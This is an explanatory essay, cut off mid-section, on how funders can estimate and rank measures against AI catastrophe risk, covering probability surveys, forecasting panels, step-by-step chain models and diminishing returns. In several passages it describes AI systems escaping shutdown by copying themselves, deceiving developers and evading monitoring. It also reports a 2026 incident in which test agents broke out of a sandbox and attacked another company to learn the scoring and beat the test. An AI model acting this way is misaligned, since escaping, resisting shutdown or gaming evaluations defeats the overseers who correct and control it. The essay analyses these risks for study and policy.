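# Managing tail risk from transformative AI: how to find the most efficient measures against unlikely catastrophes

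## What tail risk from transformative AI means, and what makes a measure efficient

Tail risk from transformative AI is the chance that very powerful artificial intelligence causes an improbable but extremely severe catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations can take measures, meaning actions to lower the chance or the harm of a catastrophe. For example, they can fund safety research, regulate developers, monitor how people use AI systems, or stockpile vaccines. They have to compare these measures because they lack the money, skilled staff and political attention to do all of them at full scale. To do so, they need to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, how far each measure lowers that likelihood, and what the reduction is worth.

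### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that could change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives three ways a system could qualify. It could do everything human scientists do to develop another technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of human labour. Or it could itself be the driving technology, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. None of these requires a machine with all the abilities of a person. This matters for risk because a system far better than any human at biology but clumsy at everything else might still count.

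Readers tend to underestimate how large a change the term "transformative AI" implies. To show the scale, Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than that of the Black Death or the two world wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions, including Karnofsky's, and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list safety risks among nine grand challenges for economists and define the term numerically. On their definition, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it, transformative AI raises the growth of total-factor productivity (output for a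 given amount of labour and capital) to at least three to five times its historical average. This definition is easier to check, but AI could help someone kill millions of people before it affected the productivity statistics, so the looser definition is more useful for thinking about catastrophes.

Tail risk is the risk from unlikely outcomes that would cause very large losses. The name comes from the thin far end, or tail, of a curve showing how likely losses of different sizes are. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, and the tail can contribute more to it than all other outcomes combined. For example, a hypothetical technology might have a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The accident adds $100 million a year to the expected loss and the disaster adds $1 billion, even though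 several generations could live with the technology and see only accidents.

A catastrophe is an outcome with deaths or damage on a national or global scale, but lawmakers and researchers set very different thresholds for it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a far lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Two forecasters who both put the chance of catastrophe at 2% may therefore disagree widely about the risk if one uses California's threshold and the other uses Chin's.

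An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The U.S. Code defines "existential risk" more narrowly, covering only outcomes that would result in extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, such as a permanent dystopia. A measure that made an unending global tyranny less likely would therefore greatly reduce existential risk under the paper's definition, but would not reduce it at all under the statutory one.

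### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm. In one route that Chin describes, a developer builds and releases an AI tool for designing biological agents. A malicious actor uses it to design a pathogen, then produces and releases the pathogen, causing a pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that groups willing to try this have existed, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with poison, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. How much AI would add to such a plot is disputed. Chin cites work on both sides about language models used alone, and considers their combination with specialised biological tools the clearer danger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers released models in 2025 with additional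 safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to large amounts of computing power, and training has left the agent with a goal its developers did not intend. The agent copies itself to servers elsewhere and keeps running when the developers try to shut it down. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that stopping such a system might require shutting down networks and data centres and, in the worst case, the power supply. A long blackout would disrupt supply chains and endanger people on life support. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a risk with "uncertain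 likelihood but potentially extreme severity", which is close to a definition of tail risk.

The two kinds overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, lists people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system as one route to loss of control.

### Less likely, or less harmful

Some measures make an event less likely, and others reduce the damage if it happens. A developer that checks who its customers are before giving them a biological design tool makes a biological attack less likely. A vaccine stockpile barely changes the chance of an attack but lowers the death toll if one occurs.

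Chin's measures against bioweapons are both upstream, where developers limit what the AI tool can do, and downstream, where health authorities make a pandemic less likely or less severe. For a sudden loss of control, he emphasizes the upstream measure of halting development before systems reach dangerous levels. Gruetzemacher thinks researchers have neglected downstream measures. He wants governments to prepare food supplies, medicine supply chains and spare power capacity in case they have to switch infrastructure off. He argues that this preparation would also make an incident less likely to grow into a catastrophe, because officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. This is plausible, and it gives funders a reason to look for low-cost measures of this kind, but he doesn't estimate what they would cost or the probabilities involved.

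Counting only the probability that harm crosses a threshold can also miss large reductions in harm. A stockpile that cuts a pandemic's toll from 10 million deaths to 1 million saves 9 million lives. It may well have prevented a catastrophe by Chin's rough standard, but not by California's, because 1 million is still far above the state's threshold of 50 deaths.

A second confusion is between relative and absolute reductions in risk. A relative reduction is a share of the current risk, and an absolute reduction is the amount by which the probability falls. If a measure lowers a 1% risk by 20%, the risk falls to 0.8%. The absolute reduction is 0.2 percentage points, or 20 basis points, where one basis point is a chance of 1 in 10,000. The same 20% cut in a risk of 0.01% removes only a fifth of a basis point. A developer may be able to estimate a relative reduction by testing what share of simulated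 attacks a safeguard stops. But comparing the costs of measures requires the absolute reduction, which can't be calculated from that share without knowing the original risk.

### Benefit per dollar

For a measure that lowers the chance of a catastrophe, the basic formula is:

**benefit per dollar = (fall in probability × loss avoided) ÷ cost**

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a figure invented for this example, and a $1 billion measure lowers its probability by 20 basis points, or 0.002. The measure then reduces the expected loss by $20 billion, which is $20 of benefit for each dollar spent. If a measure changes the size of the loss as well as its probability, the numerator of the formula becomes the old probability times the old loss, minus the new probability times the new loss.

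When two measures act on catastrophes of the same size, the more efficient one has the lower cost per basis point, which is its cost divided by the number of basis points it removes. Whether either measure is worth buying still depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is $10 trillion, removing one basis point is worth $1 billion, so on this arithmetic every measure that costs less than $1 billion per basis point is worth more than it costs.

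### An invented example with three measures

Every number in this example is invented. The chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years is 2%, or 200 basis points. Half of it comes from misuse and half from loss of control. A funder can choose among three measures. Measure A might be tighter control over access to biological design tools, and measure B might be research on how to oversee AI agents. Measure C might be better security at AI companies, which makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and for a model to escape by itself.

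| Measure | Cost | Acts on | Relative cut | Absolute cut | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion | misuse (100 basis points) | 20% | 20 basis points | $50 million |
| B | $1 billion | loss of control (100 basis points) | 30% | 30 basis points | about $33 million |
| C, taken alone | $500 million | both (200 basis points) | 5% | 10 basis points | $50 million |

B removes the most risk per dollar. A and C tie, because A removes twice as much risk as C but costs twice as much. The best choice therefore depends on the budget. A funder with $500 million can afford only C. With $1 billion the best choice is B, and with $1.5 billion it is B and C, which together remove 40 basis points of risk if their effects add up.

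A and B cost the same and act on risks of the same size, so B is more efficient only because it removes a larger share of its risk. If misuse made up 1.2 percentage points of the 2% and loss of control 0.8, A and B would each remove 24 basis points. At any split between that one and an even one, misuse is the larger risk, but B, the measure against loss of control, still removes more risk for the same money. A funder therefore cannot simply spend on the largest risk, because there may be no known way to reduce it. The efficiency of a measure is the size of the risk times the share of it that the measure removes, per dollar.

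The prices in the table are averages for each whole measure, which can mislead someone deciding where the next dollar should go. Suppose the first half of A's budget pays for the obvious fixes and removes 15 basis points, at about $33 million each, while the second half goes to harder cases and removes 5, at $100 million each. The average is still $50 million. But a funder with $1.5 billion who can stop A halfway should now fund B and the first half of A, which together remove 45 basis points, and not C. Spending should be guided by the marginal cost, which is the cost of removing the next basis point. Marginal cost does not always rise as spending increases. Half a monitoring system may catch nothing until someone pays for the other half, in which case the second half of the money removes more risk than the first.

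The same goes for whole fields. Even if past spending on AI safety research had a good average return, the next grant might do worse, because earlier grants may have already funded the best projects.

### Four assumptions that can fail

The first assumption is that the funder knows the probabilities. If the ten-year risk is really 0.2%, still split evenly, every basis point in the table costs ten times as much, but B still leads. An error in the split can change the ranking, because A overtakes B once misuse accounts for more than 60% of the total. Experts do not agree even roughly on these figures. Some consider loss of control implausible, while others think it is likely enough to need attention now.

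The funder also needs to know how much each measure reduces the risk, but nobody can observe the same decade both with and without the measure. B ranks first based on the estimate that its effect is 30%. If the true figure is 15%, a basis point of risk reduction from B costs about $67 million, and B falls to last place.

Ranking measures by benefit per dollar also requires people to agree on a finite loss for each catastrophe. The table treats a catastrophe from misuse and one from loss of control as equally bad. A funder who expects misuse to kill millions and loss of control to end the species will value each basis point of risk that B removes far more than each one that A removes. A funder who expects loss of control to end in an expensive but survivable shutdown may prefer A, and will do so if the loss from misuse is more than one and a half times the loss from the shutdown. If extinction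 counts as an infinite loss, every measure that lowers its probability at all has an infinite return, and benefit per dollar can no longer rank them.

Finally, the example assumes independence, which is perhaps the easiest assumption to overlook. It adds up the risks of misuse and loss of control as if they were separate, but a single theft of a powerful model could enable both. It gives each measure a fixed effect, although C has less risk left to remove once A and B are in place. It also leaves out dangers unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war, which could still destroy the future that the funder paid to protect.

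## Where the probabilities come from and how far to trust them

No AI catastrophe on the scale that worries researchers has happened, so nobody can estimate the probability of one by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. A funder who needs a probability must take it from people's judgement, from a model of how a catastrophe would unfold, or from smaller incidents that resemble its early stages. Published figures range from about one in a thousand to about one in two. Much of that gap arises because people had different outcomes and deadlines in mind.

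### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

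One question, in the 2023 wording quoted by *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the newer survey, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of respondents to the newer survey answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers, so a funder who uses the mean is relying heavily on that minority.

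The question had no deadline, and it covered more than deaths. A respondent who expected machines to take all political power from humans in 2200, without killing anyone, could count that as severe disempowerment. Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. In the same survey, the median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years between similar questions in the 2023 survey. Answers about extinction may well be unstable too.

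The sample is another weakness, since nine in ten of the people invited did not answer. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in these venues. It is hard to know whether those researchers would have raised or lowered the median. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience answered an adapted version of the question, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

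*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and the headline answer matched the human median. But the models learned from text that people wrote, probably including discussions of these same surveys, so the match adds little independent support for the survey.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks narrower questions with deadlines. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research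 agency, or who performed very well on a public forecasting site.

The institute asked this round of questions in late spring 2026, and Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article gives the median answers. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years. Both groups roughly doubled their figures when the institute told them to assume rapid AI progress, so their answers depend partly on how fast they expect the technology to improve.

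Superforecasters' good record is evidence of careful reasoning, but only weak evidence of skill at judging unprecedented events decades away. They earned it mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) explains that Philip Tetlock, a pioneer in the study of forecasting, made forecasters accountable by fixing an objective outcome and a deadline and then waiting. This method doesn't work well if the outcome is everyone's death. It works poorly even for a smaller catastrophe, because a forecaster who gives it a 0.88% chance by 2050 and one who gives it 10% both expect it not to happen.

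Discussion does not reliably close the gap either. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all domain experts, predicted a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, predicted 0.12%. At most one of these forecasts can be near the truth, though both groups had thought about the question at length.

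One partial remedy is to forecast smaller losses as well. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces. A group of language models forecasts AI disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths to the deaths of 10% of humanity. Harford considers this useful because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones. He reports that the models estimate the chance of the largest disaster at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Checking forecasts of small disasters is probably the best test available, but a forecaster could be good at predicting industrial accidents and still be wrong about AI systems escaping control, which would have different causes.

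### The Delphi study of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

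The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for the centralisation of power. In a second scenario, with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to address the risks, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%. The estimate for competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) fell from 16.6% to 7%. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

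These figures are much higher than the panel's, mainly because the threshold for a catastrophe is lower. In a pilot, Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. A wave of cybercrime that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in their study, while the Forecasting Research Institute's question requires around 800 million deaths. Some experts had also nominated themselves, and they rated only risks in their own field, which may worry them more than others. As few as 34 people rated some risks.

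Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur, and a reader cannot calculate it by adding the risks together. Eighteen risks at 10% or more would sum to at least 180%, and the categories overlap. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen, for example, would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The fall from 21% to 12% in the second scenario, or 900 basis points, gives a funder some reason to think that action would help, but it doesn't provide a cost per basis point. The experts received only a brief description of the efforts they were to imagine, and they may have pictured very different policies. Saeri and colleagues suggest three reasons why the highest risks fell most: the experts may have thought them easier to reduce, measures may already have been under way, or high numbers had more room to fall. The researchers could not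 separate these explanations, and they did not ask what any measure would cost.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | median 10%, quartiles 1% and 25% |
| Experts on the forecasting panel | AI directly kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | medians 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
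| Superforecasters on the same panel | AI directly kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | medians 0.1%, 0.88%, 2.4% |
| Delphi experts, without further measures | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | 18 of 24 risks at 10% or more, highest mean 21.5% |

### Is the probability low?

Many experts don't think the probability is low in the everyday sense. In the AI Impacts survey, which pooled answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. At least half of the forecasting panel's experts gave a catastrophe by 2100 at least a 5% chance. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. For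 comparison, the estimated chance of a 10-kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth is about one in 100 million a year.

Calling the risk "low-probability" is fair over one four-year term of government but misleading over a lifetime. If a 5% risk by 2100 were spread evenly, it would be about 0.07% a year, and the expert medians for 2030 and 2050 imply nearly the same rate. The chance during one term would then be about 0.3%, which many politicians would treat as remote. Over the lifetime of a child born today, it would be about one in twenty.

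The cost per basis point also depends on whose forecast a funder uses. For a measure that removes a fixed share of the risk by 2050, the cost is more than twice as high using the superforecasters' median as using the experts'.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using these numbers in policy at all. They argue that a probability alone does not justify a policy. If they predicted an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. A government that restricts people's freedom because of an AI forecast owes the public the same explanation. No validated method produced the figures for existential risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using them, on the grounds that officials often have to draw imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, because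 doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different uses of the probabilities. A funder can reasonably check whether a grant is worthwhile at both 1% and 10%. A regulator who would ban a technology at 10% but allow it at 1% needs either a better reason than a survey median or a decision rule that does not depend on a single probability.

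### Multiplying the steps

A more transparent way to reach a probability is to break the catastrophe into steps:

**P(catastrophe by one route) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …**

Joe Carlsmith used this method to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* recounts that one of his factors was how likely AI systems are to be agentic, meaning roughly that they can pursue goals through their own actions. His final estimate was above 10%. Reviewers used the same steps and reached different estimates.

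This is unsurprising, because modest differences at each step multiply. Six steps at 60% each give a total probability of 4.7%, compared with 26% at 80% each and 0.4% at 40% each. Two people who differ by 20 percentage points on each step can therefore end up far apart. The method's advantage is that they can find the step where they differ most and argue about it.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can understate a risk in several ways. One is overconfidence about each step. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and an engineer gives each failure a 1% chance. The product is one in a million. If the true chance of each failure is 5%, the product is 125 in a million. People may also forget to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A person might give a 50% chance that AI systems will deceive their developers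 and a 50% chance that they will evade monitoring, then multiply these to get 25%. But systems skilled enough to deceive developers may evade monitoring 90% of the time, which would make the combined probability 45%.

The most serious omission may be the routes nobody has listed. A chain gives the probability of only one route. If an analyst estimates a 5% risk of AI systems seizing power and overlooks a separate 4% risk from engineered pandemics, the total risk is close to 9%.

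Errors can also make the total too high. An analyst may leave out a step at which people would probably intervene, for example by cutting off an AI system's computing power after it tries and fails to escape. If that intervention would work half the time, the true figure is half the estimate. Adding the probabilities of two overlapping routes counts some catastrophes twice. A detailed story can also make each step seem more likely than it is, because the story is easy to picture.

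Causal pathway models, such as Chin's route from a biological design tool to a pandemic, set out the same kind of sequence, sometimes without numbers. They help an analyst see which steps lack evidence and where a measure could interrupt the route. The analyst must also state where the route ends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because human populations are widely dispersed and some depend less on infrastructure than others. The chance of extinction through a given process is the chance of that process multiplied by the chance that nobody survives it. For example, if an engineered pandemic had a 1% chance of occurring and a 1% chance of killing everyone if it did, the risk of extinction from it would be 0.01%, or one basis point. An analyst who counted the pandemic itself as the existential catastrophe would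 overstate the risk a hundredfold.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Every calculation of this kind could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has only given the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the probability a reader needs is:

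**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes slightly less than one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the argument's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the total.

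A flaw rate of one in a thousand is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Hospitals give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into the general theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. The chance that the argument is sound is the chance that all three parts are. Errors can be disastrous even when the theory is correct. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

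Uncertainty about a middling estimate could lower the probability as easily as raise it. But if an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher, so allowing for a flaw in the argument raises the estimate. For the same reason, someone whose argument makes catastrophe 99.9% certain should lower that figure.

The correction therefore matters less for most published AI figures, which are already between 0.1% and 20%. It matters much more when a developer claims that its safeguards make a disaster practically impossible. No well-tested theory explains how goals form in an AI system during training, so the chance that such a claim is flawed is probably far above one in a thousand. If the developer's argument put the risk at one in a billion but had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case were 1%, the total risk would be about one in a thousand.

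This formula applies to an argument, not to a forecaster's overall judgement. A superforecaster who says 0.1% may have already allowed for being wrong about how AI works, in which case a second allowance would count the same doubt twice. It helps to ask forecasters whether their number already includes this allowance.

A second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it is independent of the first, since both would then have to fail.

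### The collider assessments

Physicists faced this problem before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions could create a "killer strangelet", a particle of exotic matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of the same and eventually consume the Earth. The theoretical arguments against this were strong, and two groups also used astronomical evidence. Busza and colleagues pointed out that cosmic rays had struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to derive their main limit, a chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life.

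Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this limit by the world population of about 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit from Busza and colleagues allowed 60,000. Kent stressed that these are upper bounds, not estimates, and he thought the true risk was exactly zero if current physics is right. He objected to the claim that the bounds alone were reassuring. An official who relies only on a bound must be willing to accept a risk of that size, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

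In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues described bounds as weak as one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, they withdrew them. But Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on that first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get a new authorisation.

The case also shows how hard it is to find an independent second argument. The astronomical bounds depended on assumptions about how strangelets form and move, and neither group quantified its confidence in those assumptions. Kent notes that if the theory were wrong, the bounds might not hold either.

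Later claims about the Large Hadron Collider were even bolder. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records a physicist saying that the chance of a disaster involving black holes was less than 1 in 10^40. Even if the argument had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and disaster had only a one in a billion chance if it was flawed, the total chance would be 1 in 10^18, vastly more than the quoted figure. That is still so small that people could reasonably ignore it for many purposes.

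A quoted probability can also have no calculation to support it. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the scientists' analysis that could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

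Kent recommended that experts with no stake in an experiment assess its dangers, and that society agree beforehand on how much risk is acceptable. Both suggestions suit AI, where developers often assess their own systems. But AI has no evidence of safety comparable to the Moon's long exposure to cosmic rays. A few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence, because even with a 5% chance of catastrophe every year, there would be an 81% chance of getting through four years without one.

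### Near misses

A near miss is an event that passes through some of the steps towards a catastrophe and then stops. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from Smartmania, summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI invited in. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could beat it. According to Insider.gr, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know the break-in was happening, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

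This is strong evidence about some steps in a loss-of-control scenario. Hundreds of agents can leave a test environment, coordinate, and break into an outside company, without authorisation and without their developer noticing in time. Anyone who gave those steps a negligible probability should raise their estimate.

The evidence about the later steps is much weaker. A catastrophe would require agents to do enormous harm and withstand people's attempts to stop them, and we can't tell how likely that is from a break-in during a test. The agents were trying to beat the test, which is some comfort to anyone who feared a plan against humanity, but it is also worrying that such an ordinary aim led them to attack a real company.

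How much the incident should change an overall estimate depends on how much more likely it was under one view of AI risk than another. Suppose someone is evenly split between two views: that AI is hard to control and catastrophe has a 10% chance, or that it is manageable and the chance is 0.1%. Their estimate is about 5%. If they think such an incident was twice as likely on the first view, the estimate rises to about 6.7%. If they would have expected it equally on both views, because testers had set the agents to work on hacking, the estimate should not change. The human surveys described above all took place before July 2026, so their answers don't reflect the incident.

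A handful of disclosures also cannot establish a rate, because companies decide what to look for and what to reveal. An increase in reports might mean more incidents or better detection. Insurers have the same difficulty because they lack a record of past losses to price from. Incidents can also change the risk they are evidence about, since developers may respond by fixing the weakness or, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff he was open to doing, by slowing down. Developers could make future near misses much more informative by publishing how many comparable runs ended without one.

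## How much a measure lowers the chance of catastrophe

A funder who has settled on a probability of catastrophe still has to estimate how far each measure would lower it. Nobody can observe the same decade with and without a measure, so *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay commissioned by the charity evaluator SoGive, suggests listing the steps by which the measure is supposed to work and estimating the chance that each succeeds. It warns that the result is a personal judgement, which may not convince other people or even the person who made it.

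### From money to risk

A grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe only if several things happen in turn. The money has to buy useful work, and the work has to produce a result. Someone with power over AI systems has to adopt the result. It then has to function in the situation that matters, which may involve far more capable systems than any researcher could test. Finally, the grant gets credit only for what would not have happened without it. As a formula:

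**fall in probability = risk the result could remove × P(useful work) × P(result) × P(adoption) × P(it functions) × P(it would not have happened anyway)**

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose a funder spends $10 million on research into monitoring AI agents. The risk of a loss-of-control catastrophe is 1%, and a good monitoring method could remove a tenth of it, or 10 basis points. The funder puts the five probabilities at 80%, 30%, 40%, 25% and 50%. Their product is 1.2%, so the grant removes 0.12 basis points, at about $83 million per basis point. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.)

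Adoption can be the step most likely to fail. ALLFED, an organisation that researches how to feed people after a global disaster, could develop excellent plans and still save nobody. *Thresholds* notes that ALLFED's impact in a crisis would depend on people hearing its ideas and on someone else carrying them out.

The last link, whether the work would have happened anyway, is easy to forget because the work looks the same either way. If another laboratory would have published the same monitoring method two years later, the grant has bought two years of protection. A reader's comment on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an online essay about the value of a career in the field, lists overlooking this among the reasons simple estimates come out too high.

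Errors in the links multiply. If the funder overestimates each of the five probabilities by 50%, their product is 7.6 times too high, and the true cost is about $630 million per basis point. Independent errors would tend to partly cancel out. If each estimate were equally likely to be twice or half the true figure, the product would be off by only a factor of two in five cases out of eight. But the errors are probably not independent, since someone enthusiastic about a project tends to be optimistic at every step.

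Choosing between projects adds another bias. A funder who estimates the effects of 100 projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will often pick one whose effect they overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average. Another reader, commenting on *Microdooms*, recalled that Karnofsky argued in 2011 against taking such estimates literally "even when they're unbiased". A sensible funder will mark down a surprisingly good estimate, and by more if the evidence is thin.

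### Diminishing returns

How much a grant achieves also depends on how much other people have already spent. Analysts often assume logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. Raising the total from $10 million to $20 million then lowers risk as much as raising it from $100 million to $200 million, and the effect of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total so far.

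A measure's estimated cost-effectiveness can depend heavily on how much has already been spent on it. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety research with research on foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, which could feed people after a nuclear war darkened the sky. The food research had received under $1 million. In one version of the paper's model, the next dollar for food research was 400 times as cost-effective as a dollar for AI safety, while the hundred-millionth dollar was 6 times as cost-effective.

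*Microdooms* applies the same assumption to people. It supposes that 350 people work on AI safety and that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points. One more career would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 49 millionths, or about half a basis point. If 3,500 people already worked in the field, the same formula would give about a twentieth of a basis point. An estimate made when a field was small therefore goes out of date as the field grows, even if the rest of the estimate was right.

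Logarithmic returns fit research, where people can take the most promising projects first. They fit legislation less well, because a bill with only half the votes it needs does not pass. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, recommends asking whether work on a risk has to pass a threshold like this. If so, the value of extra money depends on the chance that it changes the result. A $5 million campaign that raises a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 34% should be credited with 4% of the law's benefits, even though it will most likely not change the outcome.

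### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders often use a shorter method to choose between whole problems before they look at single measures. They ask how much is at stake (importance), how easy it is to make progress (tractability), and how little other people are doing (neglectedness). The guide for economists describes these three considerations in words. With suitable definitions they also multiply to give the benefit per dollar:

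**importance = benefit ÷ % of the problem solved**

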